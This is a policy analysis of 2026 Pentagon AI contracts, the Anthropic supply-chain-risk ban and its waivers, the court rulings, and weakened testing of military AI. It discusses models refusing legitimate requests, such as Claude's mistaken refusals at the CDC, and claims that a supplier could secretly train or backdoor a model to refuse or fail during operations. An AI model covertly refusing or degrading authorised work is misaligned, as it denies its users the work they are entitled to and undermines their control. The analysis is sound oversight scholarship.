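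OpenAI claimed that its classified deployment had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, and that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies. The blogger thezvi contradicts part of this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Anthropic's 2025 arrangement had written bans as well as refusals, classifiers and engineers on site. The post draws on private sources, and neither contract is fully public, so outsiders cannot tell which deployment had more guardrails.

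If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, but that would withdraw the technology altogether, and only after the misuse had occurred. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's other options depend on the type of contract. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later. Tillipman noted that many of the AI deals appear to be *other transaction* agreements, a flexible kind of contract outside those rules, in which a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If a model reaches the military inside another firm's product, the developer may have to rely on its terms with that firm.

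### "Any lawful use" and the eight suppliers

OpenAI negotiated while the Pentagon was under Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract by 8 July 2026. In the same passage of his January strategy, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman argued that this covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms, because a model that refuses a lawful request on the supplier's principles is also constrained by a usage policy. If so, OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack is hard to reconcile with the department's strategy. The Pentagon had not released its standard clause by February, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog.

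By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to run their technology on classified networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gave the purpose as "lawful operational use". Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were similar across several of the companies. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, had said earlier that OpenAI and xAI accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, which referred to existing legal authorities and included some agreed safety mechanisms.

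Google signed a deal for classified work on 27 April, while its researchers were protesting against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract is not public, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes from a report on its wording by The Information, a technology news site. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

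Google's limit on weapons is wider than OpenAI's in that it expressly includes target selection and does not depend on what Pentagon policy requires. But "should not" is a recommendation, and "appropriate" leaves the standard open. The clause on safety settings is the bigger concession because, on the reported terms, safeguards are loosened at the request of the customer they are meant to restrain. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this clause with OpenAI's "full discretion".

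Such requests may often be reasonable. A filter built for the public might block a medic's question about nerve agents or an analyst's question about roadside bombs, and adjusting it would make the tool more useful without making it more dangerous. A clause covering only such mistaken refusals would have met the need.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A company spokesperson said Google remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google can still decline a project at the start. Tom's Hardware reported that it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. It has much less leverage once a general-purpose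 model is on the network and no separate project needs its consent.

### How little the law forbids

The armed forces already have to obey the law, so a lawful-use clause mainly affects the supplier, which gives up the right to object to any lawful use. The clause does give the supplier grounds to end the contract if the military breaks the law, but the supplier would have to know about the breach and be willing to accuse its customer.

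The remaining protection depends on the law, which places few limits on the two uses that suppliers worry about most. Buying bulk data about Americans is legal, as Jain explained, and American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The law of war does not specify how accurate a targeting model must be or whether a person must confirm its proposals. Officials also interpret the law before anyone else does, and Tillipman objects to governing by contract because the government acts on its own interpretation of the limits and faces a challenge months or years later, if at all.

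*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) also quotes Michael's objection to letting a private company set the military's rules, an objection that has some support even among critics of the deals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for companies to set the guardrails on a state's use of force. OpenAI accepts in its principles that democratic institutions should decide, and it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Congress passed such limits, a lawful-use clause would automatically carry them into every contract. Until then, companies that defer to the law mostly leave the decision to the Pentagon.

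The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for much of the government, first proposed similar terms, including a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and a ban on refusals based on a supplier's own policies. Its June draft dropped that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suppliers to civilian agencies could therefore have more room to set limits than suppliers to the Pentagon, where the stakes of misuse are higher.

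### The contract papers

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They include the 2025 prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. One amendment to OpenAI's contract, P00003, provides for OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* also describes a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

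OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the released document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not contain it.

The government changed its account of whether the document containing the phrase was final. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

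It is unclear whether the wording was ever in force. The first confirmation and the February signature suggest that it was, while the later retraction and both parties' denials suggest that it was not. The Pentagon's statement about active contracts would be true even if an earlier, replaced version had contained the phrase, but OpenAI's denial covers earlier versions too. The Intercept has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Releasing the signed amendment would settle most of the matter. The section with the same heading in the 27 February version is entirely blacked out.

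Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, though its meaning is less clear. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean few safeguards or none, but it could also mean fewer mistaken refusals. Suppose a model refuses 100 of every 1,000 military requests, and 90 of those refusals are errors, such as declining to summarise a report because it mentions explosives. Better training could cut the total to 10 without losing any justified refusals, while removing the safeguards would cut it to zero. A contract that rewards the lowest refusal rate would favour the model without safeguards, so a careful drafter would have asked for fewer wrong refusals and said how to count them.

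The 27 February version also has a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight", which may contain the protections OpenAI has described. None of the papers released for Google or xAI has such a section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, so its absence is weak evidence of what those companies accepted.

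## Exceptions to the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in February 2026 after the company refused the lawful-use terms that other suppliers accepted. American forces were relying on Claude at the time, so officials had to write exceptions to the ban almost as soon as they announced it.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security work. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which reconstructs the dispute from emails and sworn statements,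 the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. While the limits were in force, a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

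Pentagon officials replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. But some forms of both uses are legal, so the two limits restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and the dispute was not purely about who sets the rules.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might be sabotaged or subverted. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because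 using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth's formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. CBS News described it as the first time the government had applied this designation to an American company.

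### Could Anthropic stop Claude during an operation?

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". That month Fortune (2026) also quoted him as saying the leadership was alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He raised several risks, and the evidence for them differs.

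Anthropic showed that it could not switch Claude off remotely, and the government did not rebut its evidence. After delivering a model, the company can't access or alter it, or see what the Pentagon types into it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving it for use. The government eventually abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor.

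A supplier could more plausibly train a model to refuse certain tasks, because the refusal would then be built into the model and need no connection to the company. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral judgements. Their main example came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. In 2025 Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, and its own tests before deployment should catch common refusals but could miss a rare one.

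Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in operations. He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon took this offer of flexibility as a claim to a veto. Michael had a point about the procedure, since a commander with seconds to respond cannot wait for a company's approval. Letting a Pentagon official grant the exception and tell Anthropic afterwards would have avoided the delay, but Anthropic would have lost its power to refuse. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

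An email from Michael makes it harder to believe that he thought Anthropic might sabotage its model. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

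The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. MeriTalk quoted the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

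National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Section 4713 is broader because it covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

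Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon, while Judge Katsas reasoned that it could do so through training. Both can be right, because a company with no access to a deployed model can still train the next one to follow its limits. But most suppliers train their models to refuse some requests. If an openly declared refusal counts as manipulation, the safety stack that OpenAI describes in its Pentagon agreement could count too. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

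Hegseth had also relied on an urgency exception. Section 4713 gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but he found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The D.C. Circuit majority held that any failure to follow the procedure was harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed his decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises Anthropic's petition. In the California case, Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping a hearing. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the six months the Pentagon gave itself to stop using Claude. Michael was also still trying to agree a new contract on 4 March, which weakens the argument that stopping new installations was urgent even if removing existing ones would take months.

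Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

### Six months to remove Claude

The most important exception to the ban was in President Trump's original announcement. He told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. The Treasury and other civilian agencies stopped using Claude within about a week, while the armed forces, whose safety was the reason for the ban, kept using it.

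The practical reason for the exceptions was that the military depended on Claude and could not replace it quickly. But dependence is an awkward basis for an exception to a security ban, because an untrustworthy product does the most damage where it is most deeply embedded. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, dealt with part of this problem by telling officials to start removal with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026).

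The deadline also moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but Davies gave the department 180 days in a memo dated 6 March, which moved the date to 2 September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), she restarted the 180 days with a nearly identical memo on 2 April, making the final deadline 29 September. The April memo left out the statement that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Lin had blocked the designation a week earlier, although the Pentagon did not comment.

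These changes gave every unit 33 more days without requiring anyone to apply for an exemption or explain why they still needed Claude. An official who can reissue a deadline can therefore grant everyone an exception through what will look like routine paperwork.

### Exemptions for mission-critical work

Davies's March memo also let units apply to keep using Claude after the deadline. She would consider exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Units had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risks, and only Davies could approve it.

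The exemption rules are fairly carefully drafted. A unit that wants the software cannot grant its own exemption and has to do some work before receiving one. The requirement that no alternative exist also becomes harder to meet over time. In March, Claude was the only AI model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, so almost any important classified use could have met it. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for those networks, and a unit would have had to explain why none of their products was suitable.

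The published accounts of the memo mention no maximum length for an exemption and no duty to tell Congress. Reuters quoted Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, who expected "a flurry of waiver requests" because suppliers would struggle to prove that they had removed all of Anthropic's software. Many of these requests would concern code embedded in a contractor's product and have little to do with combat. They would fit the memo's test poorly, since such code might be hard to remove even if it isn't critical to any mission.

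### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban. Quartz reported that Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, was still using Anthropic's tools for intelligence and targeting. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly summarised large numbers of intelligence reports and found patterns in them faster than analysts could.

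Most accounts of this use come from anonymous sources, but one official confirmed it on the record. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, head of the Chief Digital and AI Office, said that the switch away from the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations was more than a month from starting, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Much of this use went through Maven, where Claude and other models helped identify possible targets. Officials used the results in one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the slow removal showed that such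 tools "are not just plug and play".

The president's phase-out and Davies's deadlines covered nearly all of this use, so it is not evidence that she granted any exemptions. The exception is the final week, because use after the deadline on Tuesday, 29 September, needed an exemption, and the BBC's sources did not say on which days of that week staff had used Claude.

These seven months also provide a modest test of Michael's fear. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon while Claude was being used in a war, and neither CBS News nor the BBC reported that the model had refused a task during an operation. The Pentagon would have had reason to keep a refusal secret, so one may still have occurred.

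### The contractor waiver in NSPM-11

In June 2026 the president responded to the dispute with a general policy on AI suppliers, NSPM-11. Under section 2(c), agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Maven, said there was "absolutely no question" that the policy came from the Anthropic dispute, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

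Section 3(b) also lets agency heads set up a process for granting exceptions. An exception must be "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security", and the listed examples are "operational imperatives", testing, sharing intelligence about threats, and "other mission-critical applications".

The necessity test is demanding, but exceptions "may include" the listed examples, so an agency can choose other grounds. The memorandum does not define an operational imperative, and the phrase does not imply urgency. A command that has built its daily intelligence work around one model could call it an operational imperative for as long as the command used it. Unlike Davies, the president did not require agencies to show that they had no alternative.

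The memorandum limits each exception to one year, which forces someone to reconsider it. But the memorandum does not prohibit renewal, so an agency could approve the same supplier every year. It also lets agency heads decide who signs a waiver.

The reporting rule is stricter. The head of the agency must report every exception in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for national security affairs and for science and technology, "without designee". The agency head therefore cannot leave the report to a subordinate and later claim not to have known about the waiver. But the report comes after the exception has begun, and the memorandum does not require the assistants to review the exception or explicitly allow them to cancel it. Section 3(b) does not require any report to Congress or the public.

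### A security ban and a safety duty

Exemptions from the Anthropic ban differ from other operational exceptions in the kind of rule they suspend. Waiving Directive 3000.09's senior review removes a check on a weapon, whereas an exemption from the ban lets the Pentagon keep using a supplier. The exemption does not excuse the Pentagon from testing the supplier's model or supervising its use. It may also preserve a safety commitment, because section 3(b) does not require the supplier to drop its own limits in return.

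| | Davies memo, March 2026 | NSPM-11, section 3(b) | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the exception suspends | Removal of Anthropic's products | Termination of a supplier's contracts | Senior review of an autonomous weapon |
| Trigger | Mission-critical activity with no viable alternative | Relationship "necessary" to national security | "Urgent military need" |
| Who decides | Chief information officer alone | Whoever the agency head's process names | Deputy secretary of defense |
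| Maximum length | None reported | One year | None |
| Conditions | Comprehensive risk plan, approved beforehand | "Appropriate" mitigation and extra oversight | None added by the waiver |
| Who learns of it | Nobody outside the Pentagon, as far as reported | Two presidential advisers | Congressional defence committees, under a later law |

A unit that wants to keep using Claude to summarise reports after the deadline must show that it has no alternative and submit a plan for managing the risk. The deputy secretary can waive the review of a weapon that selects its own targets without requiring either. If the conditions are meant to reflect how much harm a mistake could do, the directive's weapon waiver should have the stricter ones. That waiver is better in one respect, because Congress is told about it.

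Part of the difference comes from whom the drafters distrusted. Davies's memo concerned a company that the Pentagon had called hostile, whereas the directive covers the department's own weapons programmes. The directive also keeps its testing and legal duties in force after a waiver, so a risk plan may have seemed unnecessary. But Davies's memo came a week after the ban and during a war, which makes it difficult to argue that urgency leaves no time to attach conditions to an exception.

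### How many waivers

The Pentagon has not published how many exemptions Davies granted, and the White House has not released any reports it received under section 3(b). The only reported case that resembles a waiver involves Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Breaking Defense cited the NSA's use of Mythos as an example of the pressing needs for which NSPM-11 allows waivers.

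It is not clear that the NSA ever received an exception. In April, two months before the president signed the memorandum, news outlets reported that the agency was using Mythos. At that time, Lin's injunction was in force and Davies's phase-out had months to run. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the government as a whole was handling.

Michael's latest comments leave room for other exceptions. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson saying in October, without qualification, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". When CNBC asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that it was not using Claude for supply-chain work or for anything that Anthropic refused to do (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain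 Risk*, 2026). His answer is compatible with a complete ban, but also with continued use for something like cyber defence, which would probably need an exemption.

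## What exceptions do to testing

Exemptions from the Anthropic ban leave testing duties in place, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 lets officials waive any testing rule that Congress has not written into law. Tests can also be skipped without a waiver when the schedule leaves no time for them or when they were only recommended.

### What a system is meant to pass

The Pentagon has no single checklist for AI, since weapons, planning software and chatbots go through different buying procedures. Software that aims a gun at hostile drones would normally go through roughly these steps:

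1. *Requirements.* The military service writes down what the software must do, such as recognise a small drone at two kilometres in rain. The CDAO (2022), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, listed among the Responsible AI tenets that officials should build responsible AI into all applicable requirements. Officials can ignore this without anyone's permission, and testers then have no safety requirement to test against.
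2. *Engineering tests.* Engineers run the software on images it has never processed and on the tricks an enemy might try. Deadlines can cut these tests short, and the Pentagon can waive the ones that rest only on its own policy.
3. *Authority to operate.* An official accepts the security risk of connecting the software to a military network. Under *reciprocity*, one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. This is sensible when the networks are alike, though a security approval is no evidence that the software can tell a drone from a bird.
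4. *Weapon reviews.* Lawyers, weapons-safety officers and the managers of radio frequencies each examine the gun. Some autonomous weapons also need the senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive.
5. *Operational tests.* Ordinary soldiers use the gun in realistic conditions. Federal law stops a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it has finished its first round of these tests, but much AI software falls outside that law.
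6. *Updates and monitoring.* When the supplier changes the software, engineers repeat the tests that the change could affect, and somebody watches how the gun performs in service. This step is the easiest to lose, because the gun is already with the unit and an update looks like routine maintenance.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The January strategy orders officials to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, authority to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. A blocker to testing could be something that delays it, such as a shortage of test ranges, and removing that would be uncontroversial. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of those policies. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law article, takes the second reading and argues that the strategy turns governance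 from a baseline into a "negotiable exception".

The strategy also directs officials to approach "risk tradeoffs, 'equities', and other subjective questions as if we were at war", and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". An official deciding on a single waiver would normally compare a particular danger of delay with a particular gap in the tests, but the strategy favors speed before anyone has looked at either.

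Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles. The strategy's public text sets no standard or end date for waivers, and it doesn't require the Board to impose other safeguards or tell anyone outside the Pentagon. The strategy has a classified annex, but describes it as a list of special initiatives to speed up.

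The Board can waive only non-statutory rules, but these include most of the detailed rules on testing AI, such as Directive 3000.09, because the Pentagon wrote them itself. The directive's own waiver lifts the senior review but leaves the testing duty in place. Read literally, the Board's power covers the testing duty too, though nobody has publicly tested that reading. If the Board did waive the duty, the Pentagon could argue that it need not notify Congress, because the notification law covers waivers under the directive rather than waivers by the Board. The president's order in NSPM-11 that agencies test AI rigorously would still apply, because a Pentagon board cannot cancel it, but the order does not specify how much testing is rigorous.

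Michael is also in an awkward position to judge these requests. Under the strategy, the leaders of seven "pace-setting projects", which range from drone swarms to office software, report progress to him and the deputy secretary every month, and the AI office must measure how quickly the projects deploy. That office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when, according to GAO, the Pentagon moved it under Michael's research and engineering post. He can therefore waive tests for projects whose speed he is responsible for, and he also oversees the office that writes guidance on testing AI.

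None of the Board's individual decisions are public, although it would have met about ten times by now if it has kept to its monthly schedule. Some of its work was probably useful. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticised how the Pentagon is adopting AI but thought many of the barriers it had cleared away were "long overdue for removal". Publishing a list of waived rules, without naming the systems involved, would let outsiders see whether the Board has removed duplicate paperwork or safety tests.

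### Thirty days to adopt a model

The strategy makes its target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release "a primary procurement criterion", which gives the target considerable weight even though it does not formally lift any testing duty. The only other criterion it describes that way is a model's "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. The strategy gives no comparable advantage to a supplier whose model makes fewer mistakes.

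Officials could make the 30 days more workable by getting models from suppliers before public release and by preparing standard trials that testers can rerun on each new version. Both depend on having enough testers. Kane and Chaudhry noted that the Pentagon went from one supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment. If four of those suppliers each released a new model every three months, testers would receive 16 a year, or one about every 23 days. A team that spent the full 30 days on each model would often be testing two at once.

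The AI office's Responsible AI Division leads the department's *red teaming* of advanced models, which means deliberately trying to make them fail, according to a biography of the division's chief published by the National Cryptologic Foundation. In February 2026, the division had filled three of its ten posts. The services and the suppliers test models too, but the shortage leaves fewer people to check their tests.

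General-purpose models also need more testing than the software the Pentagon is used to. Engineers could test an older image-recognition program once because it did one job and stayed the same, but a model like Claude or ChatGPT does many jobs and changes often. Kane and Chaudhry cited HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark in which leading models made things up on between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models have improved, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates, but the wide range is a reason to test each task separately. A model that summarises reports well may still be bad at identifying the owner of a ship.

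Kane and Chaudhry added that skipping evaluation can defeat the purpose of moving quickly. Operators who don't know where a model fails may trust it too much, or stop trusting it after a few bad answers and work around it. In the second case, the Pentagon gains little from fielding the model on time.

Removing testing rules was evidently not enough to keep the seven pace-setting projects on schedule. Their first demonstrations were due in July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed that deadline and had made no statement on the projects' progress. Secret demonstrations may have taken place, however, and new projects often run late.

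### Cuts at the operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers of a weapon would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The services run most of the tests, while the office reviews their plans and results on major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

In a memo of 28 May 2025, Hegseth cut the office roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He called the functions he was removing redundant and not required by statute, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

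The staff cut leaves fewer independent people to read a test plan and notice that it omits jamming or bad weather, so a service facing a deadline has less reason to expect that someone will catch the omission. The cut did not waive any tests, the law still requires operational testing on major programmes, and a smaller office does not automatically mean fewer tests. But a staff cut can weaken a testing duty much as an exception would, except that it applies to every programme at once and has no trigger.

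The cuts are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plans to modernise its testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that a GAO review found two themes shared by those plans: wider use of digital engineering tools and reliance on a highly skilled workforce.

### The counter-drone memo

In late September 2026 Hegseth issued a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. The memo is not specifically about AI, though many such weapons use software to detect and track targets. It takes a more careful approach to saving time than the Board does.

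According to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, officials must use earlier approvals and test data when deciding on a comparable system. They must also use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals "when testing supports low or manageable risk". A service does not repeat a weapons-safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers generally get 10 days to finish a legal review once they have the necessary information. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the requesting unit notifies the defence secretary's office, so a missed deadline moves the decision upwards but does not approve the weapon by default.

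The memo says it does not authorise breaches of the law or compromises to the safety of the public or service members. The first assurance adds little, as no memo could authorise a breach of the law. The requirement for test results before an interim approval is more useful. A unit may get the weapon before every document is complete, but some testing has to support the decision. However, a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board could remove the test altogether.

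Reusing test data works only when the cases are comparable. A gun's good performance against small drones over a desert base does not show that it can avoid hitting light aircraft near a city airport. The announcement treats a new use as grounds for another safety review, which covers this example. Software updates are harder, as they are under Directive 3000.09, because someone has to decide whether each change is "material", and the announcement does not specify who.

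The memo also makes refusing riskier for officials than approving. An official who denies a request must send a written reason to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon's announcement mentions no similar record of the risks of approving. An official who approves a flawed weapon may therefore not have to explain the decision until the weapon fails. Requiring a short written reason for both decisions would correct this and take little time.

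### Ten projects out of 378

GAO's October 2026 report offers a rare look at how real projects handle these duties. The agency surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including all the services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and *agentic* AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

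Six of the ten officials told GAO that their offices had identified risks in using their projects in operations, according to KJZZ. Testing is meant to find risks, so this number is not in itself alarming. The other four had identified none, possibly because their projects were safe or at an early stage, or because they had not looked hard enough.

The four projects whose requirements did not match the Responsible AI tenets are a clearer cause for concern, because a team will probably not test what it leaves out of the requirements. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. In the three projects whose officials were unsure, an update that makes the system worse may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

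According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. These problems would make testing harder even for a team with plenty of time.

The tenets were only a memo, so a team could leave them out of its requirements without having to request a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board or anyone else, or explain why. Under a binding rule, even one with generous waivers, the team would have had to explain the omission in its waiver request.

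The survey cannot show how common these gaps are. GAO warned that its findings do not generalise. It covered ten projects, fewer than 3 percent of the 378 that the Pentagon had counted, and Pentagon officials thought that count was probably too low. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, which it did not, three uncertain answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The answers are also officials' descriptions of their own projects, which are weaker evidence than test records.

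The survey cannot measure the effect of the January strategy, because GAO collected the answers between 12 June and 14 August 2025, five months before Hegseth signed the strategy. The answers show that some projects had gaps in testing and monitoring before the Board existed. Asking the same ten teams again would be a simple way to find out whether those gaps have grown.

Some of the weaknesses predate the current administration's push for speed. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two documents defining the AI office's role were still in draft in June 2024. The department called for a formal charter for the council that coordinates the work in its 2022 Responsible AI plan, but GAO found in 2026 that the council still had none. The Pentagon agreed to write one and to address the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

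### Lower thresholds and the cost of delay

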